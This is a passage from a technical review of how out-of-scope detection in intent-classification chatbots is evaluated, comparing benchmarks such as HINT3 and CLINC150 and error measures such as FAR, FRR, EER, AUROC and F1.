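| HINT3 dataset | Business | Intents | Training examples | In-scope test queries | Out-of-scope test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
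| SOFMattress | Mattresses | 21 | 328 | 231 | 166 |
| Curekart | Fitness supplements | 28 | 600 | 452 | 539 |
| Powerplay11 | Online gaming | 59 | 471 | 275 | 708 |

Between 42% and 72% of the test messages were out-of-scope, compared with 18% in CLINC150's unmodified test set. Many of the out-of-scope messages were about the business itself. For example, a mattress customer asked "how can you deliver" during Covid, and all four commercial and open-source platforms tested classified it as a question about which postcodes the company delivers to.

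The training examples are also less tidy than CLINC150's. Specialists studied past queries and then wrote the examples by imitating users. Some intents have many more examples than others. The users' own messages contain slang, spelling mistakes and sentences that mix languages.

Real queries are harder to label, though. Two annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the messages, depending on the dataset, before specialists settled the disagreements. For example, the mattress bot's intent for offers includes "20 % discount available on emi" (in instalments), but "If I order now do i get 20% discount in lockdown period" is labelled out-of-scope. Arora and colleagues also labelled every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out-of-scope, even if it asked for something the chatbot could do. In those cases a classifier scores better by turning away a customer the chatbot could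 have helped.

HINT3 is still one of the few public sources of real out-of-scope queries. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) used it alongside 6,492 messages from the authors' own deployed system, and *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) included all three HINT3 datasets in a comparison of 41 models. Pinhanez and Cavalin used HINT3 and CLINC150 with the out-of-scope queries collected for those datasets and held nothing out.

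### Are held-out intents too easy?

Larson and colleagues object to holding out intents because the resulting queries come from a few coherent classes that differ substantially from those the classifier has learned. Their own queries cover many topics and are often similar to supported queries.

The point about coherence is a strong one. Messages from the same intent tend to succeed or fail together: if a classifier accepts one request to order cheques, it will probably accept most of the others. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information this costs. If $n$ messages come in groups of $m$, and the correlation between errors within a group is $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

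$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent messages. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3. The 900 held-out queries in one CLINC150 draw, which come in groups of 30, are then worth about 93 independent ones. With Larson and colleagues' limit of four queries per prompt, the same correlation would leave their 1,000 worth more than 500.

But held-out intents can be similar to the rest. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) held out intents from the same domain as the ones they kept. They found queries with these held-out intents harder to reject than the queries Larson and colleagues collected.

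Out-of-scope queries can be near or far. A near query asks for something in the chatbot's own domain that it does not support, such as an unsupported banking service. A far query is outside that domain, such as asking a banking bot for a TV show. The words alone don't always show which kind a query is. In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a shop's chatbot that can sell phones. A question about the latest Galaxy S model is near, and one about galaxies made of gas and dust is far.

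Zhang and colleagues treated CLINC150's banking and credit card domains as separate chatbots with 15 intents each. They held out five intents from each chatbot, choosing ones that closely resembled some of the remaining ten. In banking, for example, they removed "freeze account" but kept "account blocked", and removed "bill due" but kept "bill balance". They also held out 27 of BANKING77's 77 intents at random. They used the out-of-scope queries collected for CLINC150 as far queries. To check that these were far, they read 100 of them and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards.

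They then trained several language encoders and applied a threshold to the highest probability, choosing the threshold separately for near and far queries. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, which generally performed best, with ten training examples per intent. A supported query counts as correct only if the classifier accepts it and gives it the right intent.

| Test | Supported queries correct, near test | Near queries rejected | Supported queries correct, far test | Far queries rejected |
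|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | 76.6% | 86.4% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | 81.0% | 83.9% | 87.5% | 94.6% |
| BANKING77 | 59.7% | 79.1% | 70.3% | 94.0% |

With near queries in the test, the classifier rejected fewer unfamiliar queries and also got fewer supported ones right. In banking, its accuracy on supported queries was 12.6 points lower than in the far-query test because the threshold had to be stricter. With five examples per intent, accuracy on supported banking queries happened to be 83.8% in both tests, so the rejection rates can be compared more directly. RoBERTa rejected 97.0% of far queries but only 78.4% of near ones, so the share it wrongly accepted was about seven times as large for near queries.

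Shared words do not fully explain the confusion. When Zhang and colleagues blanked out the five most common words shared by confusing pairs of intents, the classifier still got most of the pairs wrong. More training data did not remove the confusion either, since a RoBERTa model trained on all available examples was more confident about near queries than one trained on five examples per intent.

The BANKING77 result is the best evidence against Larson and colleagues' view, because nobody picked its 27 held-out intents to be difficult. If all of a chatbot's intents are about banking, any held-out intent will be too. The CLINC150 results show that queries close to supported intents can be hard, but not how hard a typical unsupported intent is, because the five intents tested were chosen for their resemblance to supported ones.

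Whether a query is near also depends on the chatbot. "What is the cashback rate for my credit card" is near for a bot that reports rewards balances and far for one that only plays music. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, compare CLINC150's out-of-scope queries with all 150 intents and describe many as close to a supported one. Zhang and colleagues compared them with a single domain, which is why their check seems to contradict this. Papers also apply the labels inconsistently. Qian and colleagues count HINT3's real out-of-scope queries as far, although Arora and colleagues say that the test set includes relevant questions about each business.

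### When the test is too easy or too hard

Holding out intents makes a test too easy when few similar intents remain in the chatbot. The extreme case is removing whole domains. *Integration of Old and New Knowledge for Generalized Intent Discovery* (2025), which is about finding new intents in unlabelled messages, does this in one of its settings. A classifier trained without any travel intents can reject a travel question by its topic alone. Keeping only 25% of CLINC150's intents has a similar but smaller effect. The draws by Pinhanez and colleagues kept 80% and avoid this problem, so Larson and colleagues' complaint that held-out classes are unlike the rest applies to them only weakly.

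A test is too hard when it treats a query as out-of-scope even though a supported intent would have served the customer well enough. Zhang and colleagues held out BANKING77's intent for card delivery estimates but kept the one for cards that have not arrived. If someone asks when a new card will come, an answer from the remaining intent may be useful, but the test counts it as a false acceptance. Some messages also fit two intents. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a customer wants to talk to an agent about a retirement account, and the chatbot has one intent for agents and another for retirement accounts. If a draw removes the agent intent, the test treats this message as out-of-scope even though the chatbot still handles retirement accounts.

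This kind of overlap is likely in a bot with hundreds of intents on one subject, like the Brazilian bank's, so false acceptance rates from such tests probably overstate the harm to customers. These rates may still be closer to those of a business chatbot in use than rates from tests with far queries are. Qian and colleagues, who worked on an IBM platform with more than 10,000 customers, report that supported and unsupported queries in business chatbots often belong to the same domain.

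Their own benchmark contains both kinds. They held out random intents making up about 25% of the training data and kept any out-of-scope queries a dataset had already collected. For the full CLINC150, the resulting test set had 3,390 in-scope queries, 1,110 queries from held-out intents and 1,000 collected out-of-scope queries. Scores for near and far queries are most useful when reported separately, because a single average depends on how many of each the test includes.

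### Thresholds, labels and draws

Even well-chosen queries give misleading results if researchers also use them, or very similar ones, to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose their threshold on a separate development set, but its near queries came from the same held-out intents as those in the test. Developers don't have examples of the new requests users will make in future, so Zhang and colleagues' figures for near queries are probably optimistic. Larson and colleagues also used out-of-scope queries to choose thresholds, but these came from different prompts than the test queries. Qian and colleagues put 3,700 messages from CLINC150's held-out intents into the training data as examples of what to reject, so their test measures how well a classifier recognises known unsupported requests. Arora and colleagues instead show results for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1. The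 best of these results is the most a classifier could achieve, and a developer choosing a threshold in advance may well do worse.

Lin and Xu avoided the problem by removing held-out intents from the validation data too, and gave the highest-probability rule a fixed threshold of 0.5. This put the rule at a different disadvantage. Their SNIPS dataset has seven intents, so keeping 25% leaves about two. When two probabilities add up to one, the higher is always at least 0.5, so the rule can never reject a query. Its F1 for unknown intents in that setting was 0.0.

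Rashwan and colleagues say they tuned their threshold on in-scope messages only, but their validation set also contained 221 general questions from outside the chatbot's domain. These questions are very different from supported queries, so a threshold that separates the two may be too lenient for unsupported queries that resemble supported ones.

Mislabelled queries cause smaller errors, at least in CLINC150. Besides the weather request mentioned earlier, Löwe and Silcock found five requests to change the name on a credit card account under the intent for changing a PIN. Three messages about a lost school report card were labelled as reports of lost bank cards. A classifier would be right to reject these eight queries, but the test would count them as false rejections, about 0.2% of the 4,500 in-scope queries. That matters only when comparing very good classifiers. Disagreement over labels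 is a more serious concern in HINT3, where one message in the mattress test makes up 0.4% of the in-scope queries.

The choice of held-out intents can affect the results much more. For one classifier on the Brazilian bank's data, Cavalin and colleagues report an average false rejection rate of 32.0% with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. If that is the spread between draws of held-out intents, the uncertainty in the average is 7.8 divided by the square root of the number of draws, or 4.5 points for three draws, 3.5 for five and 1.7 for twenty. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) averages its intent detection results over three runs. Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier ten times but used the same held-out intents throughout, so their repeated runs measure only how much the training varies. A different five banking intents might have been easier or harder to reject.

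Researchers can learn more from a few draws by testing every classifier on the same ones, since a difficult draw then affects all of them. Rashwan and colleagues used ten random seeds, 0 to 9, from an existing toolkit for this kind of test. Anyone who uses the same seeds and selection code gets the same held-out intents and can compare two classifiers draw by draw.

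## The error rates and what each one hides

Even on the same test queries, a comparison of two classifiers depends on which mistakes the researchers count. Most papers on rejection count the out-of-scope queries a classifier accepts and the in-scope queries it rejects. Neither count includes in-scope queries that the classifier accepts but assigns to the wrong intent.

### Four rates and an example

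The false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR) both depend on the threshold:

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{accepted out-of-scope queries}}{\text{all out-of-scope queries}} \qquad \text{FRR} = \frac{\text{rejected in-scope queries}}{\text{all in-scope queries}}$$

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate (FAR) but raises the false rejection rate (FRR). The equal error rate (EER) is their value at the threshold where they are equal. On a finite test set they may never be exactly equal, so Pinhanez and colleagues use the threshold where they are closest. Their telecom tests have about 60 out-of-scope messages each, so one message changes the FAR by 1.7 points, and the two rates could still differ by almost a point at that threshold.

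The in-scope error rate (ISER) measures how well the classifier chooses between intents when it accepts everything:

$$\text{ISER} = \frac{\text{in-scope queries given the wrong intent, with no rejection}}{\text{all in-scope queries}}$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope queries. The counts below are invented, and all three columns describe the same classifier.

| | No rejection | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.75 |
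|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope, accepted, right intent | 930 | 870 | 840 |
| In-scope, accepted, wrong intent | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| In-scope, rejected, best guess right | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| In-scope, rejected, best guess wrong | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Out-of-scope, accepted | 200 | 40 | 28 |
| Out-of-scope, rejected | 0 | 160 | 172 |
| FRR | 0% | 10% | 14% |
| FAR | 100% | 20% | 14% |
| In-scope accuracy with rejection | 93% | 87% | 84% |

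The ISER is 7% in every column because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The EER is 14%, at a threshold of 0.75. The last row is the share of in-scope queries that the classifier accepts and assigns the right intent, which is what matters to customers with a supported request.

### From speech systems to chatbots

FAR, FRR and EER were already in use for spoken language systems. In *Out-of-Domain Utterance Detection Using Classification Confidences of Multiple Topics*, Lane, Kawahara and colleagues (2007) tested a phrasebook program that translated travellers' spoken Japanese into English. The program had to detect speech unrelated to travel. Its detector gave only a yes or a no, so the FAR and the FRR together covered every error it could make.

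Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Neural sentence embedding using only in-domain sentences for out-of-domain sentence detection*, applied the same formulas to a Korean dialogue system with eight domains, and they too defined the task as a yes-or-no decision. Ryu, Koo and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-domain Detection based on Generative Adversarial Network*, reported only the EER. Their best method reached 8.96%, compared with 9.24% for an earlier one, a difference of about three in-scope and two out-of-scope sentences on their test set. The EER doesn't measure whether the system understood the sentences it accepted.

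An intent classifier also has to choose an intent, so *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2019) added two more rates. The class error rate is the share of in-scope messages that the classifier gets wrong. The combined rate applies the EER threshold to in-scope messages and must count both those rejected and those accepted but given the wrong intent, because most of the published values are well above the EER. That makes it 100% minus in-scope accuracy with rejection. The paper describes it as counting only rejected messages, but that would be the FRR, which equals the EER at this threshold.

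Pinhanez and colleagues kept the EER and the class error rate, which they renamed ISER, but not the combined rate. Pinhanez and Cavalin did the same. Neither of the rates they kept measures how many supported queries a chatbot still handles correctly once it starts rejecting, although together they set limits on that number.

### What rejection costs supported queries

At any threshold, each in-scope query falls into one of four groups. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be their shares of all in-scope queries:

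| | Best guess right | Best guess wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | $a$ | $c$ |
| Rejected | $b$ | $d$ |

In-scope accuracy with rejection is $a$. The ISER is $c + d$, since it counts every wrong guess whether or not the classifier would go on to reject the query. The four shares add up to one, so

$$a = 1 - (c + d) - b = 1 - \text{ISER} - b$$

In-scope accuracy with rejection equals 100% minus the ISER and minus the share of queries that the classifier classified correctly but rejected. At a threshold of 0.70 in the example, that is 100% − 7% − 6% = 87%.

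The correct answers lost to rejection are all in $b$, which the ISER leaves out. Two classifiers with an ISER of 7% could therefore differ widely in how many correct answers they reject, and a new classifier with the same ISER as an old one may still handle fewer supported queries once both start rejecting.

The FRR has the opposite fault. It equals $b + d$, so it also includes queries that the chatbot would have answered wrongly anyway. At 0.70 the FRR is 10%, but accuracy falls by only 6 points. Wrong guesses make up 40% of the rejected in-scope queries in the example, compared with 7% of all in-scope queries. Real classifiers tend to show the same pattern, because queries that are hard to classify often get low confidence scores.

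Tan and colleagues tested classifiers on 42 chatbots from a commercial service, where many intents had few examples, and their results show how much this matters. The table gives results for an ordinary convolutional network (CNN), a prototypical network, and their own version of the prototypical network. A prototypical network compares a message with the average of each intent's examples. The last column is the combined rate minus the ISER.

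| Classifier | EER | ISER | Combined rate | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 26.4% | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8% |
| Prototypical network | 26.9% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 12.0% |
| Tan and colleagues' network | 24.1% | 29.6% | 40.8% | 11.2% |

The CNN has a marginally lower equal error rate (EER) than the prototypical network, but at the EER threshold it handles only 22.4% of supported messages correctly, compared with 55.5% for the prototypical network. Rejection barely lowers the CNN's accuracy on supported messages, but only because the CNN classified so few of them correctly without rejection.

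### Limits on the missing figure

When a paper gives the ISER and the FRR but not the accuracy with rejection, a reader can still work out a range for it. The rejected queries that were right are some part of all the rejected in-scope queries, so $b$ lies between zero and the FRR. Accuracy is lowest if every rejected query was right. It also cannot exceed $1 - \text{ISER}$, the accuracy without rejection, or $1 - \text{FRR}$, the share of in-scope queries accepted at all. Therefore

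$$1 - \text{ISER} - \text{FRR} \;\le\; a \;\le\; 1 - \max(\text{ISER}, \text{FRR})$$

In the example, the range is 83% to 90% at a threshold of 0.70 and 79% to 86% at 0.75. Its width equals the smaller of the two rates, unless they add up to more than 100%, in which case the lower limit is zero. The range is therefore narrow for a classifier that rarely confuses its intents.

Shen and colleagues, for instance, report 96.8% accuracy on CLINC150 for a standard RoBERTa classifier, measured without rejection. With the highest softmax probability as the confidence score, its equal error rate was 10.8%. At the threshold that produces this rate, the classifier would have rejected 10.8% of in-scope queries and handled between 86.0% and 89.2% correctly, at least 7.6 points below the published accuracy.

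The limits are also useful for checking published figures. Tan and colleagues report an EER of 47.7% and a combined rate of 42.8% for the CNN on product reviews, their other dataset. The combined rate includes every rejected in-scope message, so it can't be lower than the FRR, which should equal the EER. Possibly the FAR and FRR differed noticeably at the threshold they used, and the reported EER is the average of the two.

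### Why a higher threshold never raises in-scope accuracy

Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections and doesn't change which intent scores highest, so the share of in-scope queries that the classifier gets right but rejects can't shrink. In-scope accuracy stays the same only if the classifier had the wrong intent for every additional in-scope query it rejects.

Accuracy among accepted queries rises from 93.0% without rejection to 96.7% at a threshold of 0.70 (870 of 900) and 97.7% at 0.75 (840 of 860), because rejected queries no longer count toward the total. It is a reasonable measure of how far to trust the answers the chatbot gives, but a misleading measure of service, since a chatbot that answered only one query, correctly, would score 100%.

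If a paper reports that in-scope accuracy rose when its method started rejecting queries, either the paper calculated accuracy over a different total or something besides the threshold changed. For example, retraining the classifier can raise accuracy by changing its best guesses.

### Comparing false acceptances fairly

In the example, a stricter threshold alone lowers the FAR from 20% to 14%, so researchers should compare classifiers' FARs at the same FRR.

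Lane and colleagues made this comparison in 2007. Their baseline had an EER of 18.9%, meaning that its FAR and FRR were both 18.9% at the same threshold. Their own detector had an EER of 10.0%, roughly half the baseline's. When they set it to the baseline's FRR of 18.9%, its FAR was 3.5%, so it accepted less than a fifth as many out-of-scope phrases as the baseline.

*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In its tests on CLINC150, a retrieval step picks candidate intents for each query, and a model then chooses one or rejects the query. When the number of candidates rose from two to ten, the share of out-of-scope queries caught by a model called Laya rose from 83.0% to 99.0%, but its false rejection rate for queries whose correct intent was among the candidates rose from 15.2% to 48.8%.

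Giving two classifiers the same threshold does not make them equally strict. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018), a paper on image recognition, shows this by squaring every score a classifier produces. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order, so the squared version can make the same decisions with a suitable threshold. But a score of 0.80 becomes 0.64, so a threshold of 0.70 now rejects a query it would have accepted.

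Of two classifiers with the same false rejection rate, one may reject mostly in-scope queries it would have misclassified, and the other mostly queries it would have classified correctly. To account for whether each classifier picks the right intent, researchers can set both to the same false acceptance rate and compare their accuracy on in-scope queries with rejection turned on.

### The trouble with the equal error rate

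The EER does have some advantages as a summary. If a new classifier has a lower EER than an old one, both of its error rates are lower when each classifier is set to its equal point. The EER also doesn't depend on the mix of queries in the test. A classifier that is wrong on 14% of in-scope queries and 14% of out-of-scope queries is wrong on 14% of any mixture of them. *ProtoInfoMax* (2021) writes the EER as the share of all accept-or-reject decisions that are wrong, which is correct only where the two rates are equal.

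But a business has no particular reason to want equal rates. When the rates are equal in the example, the chatbot rejects 140 supported requests and lets through 28 unsupported ones. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to that point loses 30 correct answers and stops only 12 more out-of-scope queries. A company whose chatbot asks for confirmation before it acts might well prefer a threshold of 0.70 or lower.

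Others would want a stricter threshold. In *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting*, Kim and Kim (2018) treated the FAR as a limit that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa must meet. Within that limit, they aimed for the highest possible accuracy and treated the FRR as less important. They compared classifiers at FARs of 5% to 6% on one dataset and 1% to 2% on another. On the first, one of their models had a FAR of 9.75% when they set no limit. Holding it to 5% lowered the model's accuracy from 91.1% to 88.3%, a drop that an EER would not have shown.

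Lane and colleagues also reported a small trial at a single setting, in which their system accepted 86% of 139 travel dialogues and rejected all 12 dialogues on other subjects, for an FRR of 14% and a FAR of zero. Twelve dialogues are too few to show that the true FAR was close to zero, because a system with a true FAR of 20% would still reject all 12 about 7% of the time.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

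Many papers report a false positive rate instead of a FAR or an FRR. Its meaning depends on which class the researchers call positive. Shen and colleagues call in-scope queries positive, so their false positives are out-of-scope queries that the classifier accepts. Owen and colleagues call out-of-scope queries positive, so their false positives are in-scope queries that the classifier rejects.

The difference carries over to a popular measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which papers write as FPR95 or FPR@95.

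| | Shen and colleagues | Owen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive class | In-scope | Out-of-scope |
| Threshold | Accepts 95% of in-scope queries | Rejects 95% of out-of-scope queries |
| Rate reported | Share of out-of-scope queries accepted | Share of in-scope queries rejected |
| In the terms used here | FAR when FRR is 5% | FRR when FAR is 5% |

The example classifier would score quite differently under the two definitions. An FRR of 5% requires a threshold below 0.70, where the FAR is at least 20%. A FAR of 5% requires a threshold above 0.75, where the FRR is at least 14%. Lower is better under both definitions, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which one was used.

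Knowing which class a paper calls positive does not always tell the reader what its FPR95 measures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, treats unfamiliar inputs as the positive class in most of its formulas, but its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, as in Shen and colleagues' version. It notes that other studies report the reverse. The term "error rate" can also be unreliable. *ProtoInfoMax* takes "class error rate" from earlier work, but its formula gives an accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of in-scope examples.

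An advantage of Shen and colleagues' version of FPR95 is that it compares false acceptance rates at equal false rejection rates. However, the choice of 5% is arbitrary, and neither version measures whether accepted queries go to the right intent.

### AUROC

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positive queries the classifier identifies correctly against its false positive rate across all thresholds.

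The area also has a simpler meaning, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* gives as a formula. If $S^{+}$ is the unfamiliarity score of a random out-of-scope query and $S^{-}$ that of a random in-scope query, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-})$$

The example has 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 pairs of one in-scope and one out-of-scope query. An AUROC of 95% means the out-of-scope query looks less familiar in 190,000 of them, counting each tie as half. Random scores would give 50%. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, and squaring the confidence scores does not change it.

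AUROC is still in common use. *Does Personalization Break Trust?* (2026), which tests whether teaching a classifier a user's own new intents harms rejection, reports it alongside F1. But as *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out, AUROC measures only how well a classifier separates known inputs from unknown ones. A classifier could have a perfect AUROC and still send every supported query to the wrong intent.

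AUROC also gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of all supported queries. Shen and colleagues tested ODIN, which rescales the raw scores before softmax, and a later variant called Generalized ODIN. Using the BERT encoder on CLINC150, ODIN had the higher AUROC, 96.2% against 95.8%. But when both methods accepted 95% of supported queries, ODIN accepted 16.5% of out-of-scope queries and Generalized ODIN accepted 13.0%.

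A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a developer will find a good threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that a perfect score guarantees only that at least one error-free threshold exists. Suppose every in-scope query has a confidence score above 0.99 and every out-of-scope query falls between 0.97 and 0.99. The AUROC is 100%, but a developer who sets the threshold at 0.95 accepts every out-of-scope query. *SCOPE* (2026), which deals with rejection in services built on large language models, gives this as one reason researchers should treat rejection as a calibrated gate and not just as a scoring exercise.

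### F1 on supported and unsupported queries

For a supported intent, as for out-of-scope queries, F1 combines precision, the share of messages the classifier assigns to that intent that belong there, and recall, the share of the intent's own messages that the classifier assigns to it. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* follows the usual practice of reporting the average of the supported intents' F1 scores, a separate F1 for out-of-scope queries, and accuracy over the whole test set.

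The average weights rare and common intents equally. The table below pools the supported intents instead because the example has no counts for individual intents.

| Measure | No rejection | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy with rejection | 93.0% | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| F1, supported intents | 84.5% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| F1, out-of-scope | 0% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy over all queries | 77.5% | 85.8% | 84.3% |

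At a threshold of 0.70, rejection raises F1 on supported intents by 5 points, although the chatbot handles 60 fewer supported queries correctly. It rejects 160 out-of-scope queries and 40 supported queries that it would otherwise have misclassified, which raises precision from 77.5% to 92.6%. This gain outweighs the fall in recall from 93% to 87%.

Rashwan and colleagues report high F1 scores for *DROID* on both supported and out-of-scope queries, with no marked trade-off between the two, and conclude that thresholding improves rejection without eroding performance on supported intents. Those scores can't establish that rejection does no harm on supported queries, because F1 on supported intents can rise even as the chatbot rejects supported queries it would have classified correctly. Comparing in-scope accuracy with and without the threshold would measure that loss directly.

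Accuracy over all queries depends on the mix of queries in the test, just as F1 does. With 1,000 out-of-scope queries instead of 200, and the same FAR and FRR, in-scope accuracy would not change, but overall accuracy would be 83.5% at a threshold of 0.70 and 85.0% at 0.75, so the stricter threshold would now look better.

### Plotting correct answers against false acceptances

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which accounts for whether the classifier chooses the right intent. For each threshold, it plots the share of known inputs that the classifier accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. For a chatbot, these are in-scope accuracy with rejection and the FAR. The classifier in the example would have points at 93% accuracy with a FAR of 100%, at 87% with a FAR of 20%, and at 84% with a FAR of 14%. The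 curve's height at its right-hand end is always one minus the ISER, and its fall towards the left is the in-scope accuracy lost to rejection.

Dhamija and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and tested whether it would reject characters from the Devanagari script. Using softmax scores, the share of digits that the network accepted and correctly identified fell from 90.1% at a FAR of 10% to 7.8% at a FAR of 1%.

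Two curves can also cross. In another of their image tests, training with a "none of these" class gave 60.5% correct at a FAR of 10%, compared with 58.6% for a competing method. At a FAR of 1%, the competing method was ahead, with 35.0% against 34.3%. The area under each curve would not show this. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports that researchers sometimes cannot calculate the area. Some classifiers give so many inputs a probability of 1, to within rounding, that no threshold produces a low FAR, and the curve ends before it reaches the low rates.

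OSCR curves can also hide failures on rare intents. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* notes that large classes dominate the accuracy figure when classes differ in size, so a chatbot could fail nearly every query for a rare intent with little effect on the curve. The curve also does not distinguish rejected in-scope queries from misclassified ones. At a threshold of 0.70, the example chatbot fails 130 of its 1,000 supported queries: it asks 100 customers to rephrase and answers the wrong question for the other 30. Readers can separate these two groups only if the FRR is reported next to the curve.

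## What rejection costs with standard classifiers and training methods

Larson and colleagues released CLINC150 and used it to compare seven classifiers under three rejection rules: an extra "none of these" class, a threshold on the highest probability, and a filter that runs before the intent classifier. They report in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall (the share of out-of-scope queries rejected, or 100% minus the false acceptance rate) for each. The best classifier sorted almost 97% of supported queries correctly, but none rejected more than 66% of the unsupported ones.

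### The 2019 results

The table compares three of the seven classifiers. The support vector machine (SVM) works from word counts. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that takes ready-made sentence embeddings as input. BERT is a language encoder that was trained to predict missing words in a large amount of text. Larson and colleagues then trained it further on CLINC150. Each cell gives in-scope accuracy, then out-of-scope recall.

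| Rejection rule | SVM | MLP | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 out-of-scope examples | 91.0% / 14.5% | 93.5% / 47.4% | 96.9% / 40.3% |
| Threshold | 88.2% / 18.0% | 93.4% / 49.1% | 96.2% / 52.3% |
| Extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples | 90.1% / 29.8% | 94.1% / 53.9% | 96.7% / 59.2% |
| Filter, in-scope data cut to 1,000 queries | 88.4% / 32.2% | 90.1% / 52.8% | 94.4% / 46.5% |
| Filter, Wikipedia sentences added | 89.3% / 37.7% | 92.9% / 32.4% | 96.0% / 40.4% |

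An in-scope query that is rejected never reaches its correct intent, so the in-scope accuracy figures should already reflect the accuracy lost to rejection. But the table has no row for accuracy without rejection, so readers can only compare the rejection rules with each other.

With BERT, the threshold classified about 30 fewer of the 4,500 supported test queries correctly than the extra class did, but it rejected 120 more of the 1,000 unsupported ones. The trade-off was much worse with the SVM, where the threshold classified about 126 fewer supported queries correctly and rejected only 35 more unsupported ones.

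Both filters had 250 out-of-scope training examples, so they are fairly compared with the extra class trained on the same 250. BERT's filter with the reduced in-scope data was 2.3 points worse than that extra class on in-scope accuracy and 12.7 points worse on recall. The Wikipedia sentences improved both measures for the SVM, but recall fell for the MLP and BERT, the two classifiers with the best in-scope accuracy. Larson and colleagues nonetheless write that the sentences appeared to help on both measures.

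Increasing the out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250 raised the out-of-scope recall of all seven classifiers by between 6.5 and 22.5 points, while in-scope accuracy changed by less than a point. Rasa, an open-source chatbot toolkit, had the highest recall, at 66.0%. Xu and colleagues found that adding out-of-scope examples hurt performance on the supported intents, so the effect on in-scope accuracy may have been small here because 250 examples are only 1.6% of the training set.

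The proportion of out-of-scope examples in the training data seems to matter as well as their number. When Larson and colleagues halved the in-scope training data to 50 queries per intent and kept the same 100 out-of-scope examples, out-of-scope recall rose for every classifier, though for BERT only from 40.3% to 40.9%. In-scope accuracy also fell for every classifier, by up to 4.5 points, so removing in-scope data is a poor way to improve rejection.

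### The low recall is partly a choice of setting

Larson and colleagues treated out-of-scope as one more intent and chose the threshold with the best validation score across all intents. The validation set had 3,000 in-scope queries and only 100 out-of-scope ones. If the score was plain accuracy, a threshold that lost 30 correct in-scope answers (1%) would lower the score unless it also caught at least 30 more of the out-of-scope queries. This rule therefore tends to produce low thresholds. With less training data, it sometimes led to almost no rejections. Rasa's out-of-scope recall under the rule fell from 31.2% to 1.0% with 50 examples per intent, and to zero when the intents had uneven numbers of examples.

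Shen and colleagues also trained BERT on CLINC150 and reported results at a stricter setting. Their classifier rejected queries whose highest softmax probability fell below a threshold, which was set to accept 95% of in-scope queries. It rejected 78.0% of out-of-scope queries. Its accuracy without rejection was 96.2%, so at that threshold it must have accepted and correctly classified between 91.2% and 95.0% of in-scope queries. If the two BERT classifiers were about equally good, raising recall from 52% to 78% lowered in-scope accuracy by between one and five points. Many developers would accept that loss, though some with a high volume of routine requests would not.

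The extra class also turns out to be lenient. The RoBERTa classifier that Rodrigues and Vas trained in 2026 had the same 250 out-of-scope examples, and its 96.0% in-scope accuracy and 58.1% recall are slightly below BERT's 2019 results. They also give an F1 of 73.0% for out-of-scope queries, from which a reader can work out the precision $p$, the share of rejections that were right. With recall $r$,

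$$p = \frac{F_1\, r}{2r - F_1} = \frac{0.730 \times 0.581}{1.162 - 0.730} \approx 98\%$$

The classifier correctly rejected 581 out-of-scope queries and wrongly rejected an estimated 11 in-scope ones, or 0.2% of them. It made about 180 errors on in-scope queries, nearly all of them from assigning the wrong intent. The simplest classifier, which uses word counts, wrongly rejected an estimated 44 in-scope queries. It had 90.7% in-scope accuracy and 36.4% out-of-scope recall.

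The standard extra class causes almost no false rejections of supported queries, but it lets through about two in five unsupported ones. These results don't show that a classifier has to keep that balance between the two errors.

### Training under a limit on false acceptances

Kim and Kim built the limit on false acceptances into training. Their task was to send requests to Alexa to one of 21 domains, such as weather or bookings, or to reject them. One network learned both jobs, and the quantity it minimised was, in outline,

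$$L = (2-\lambda)\,L_{\text{in}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{out}}$$

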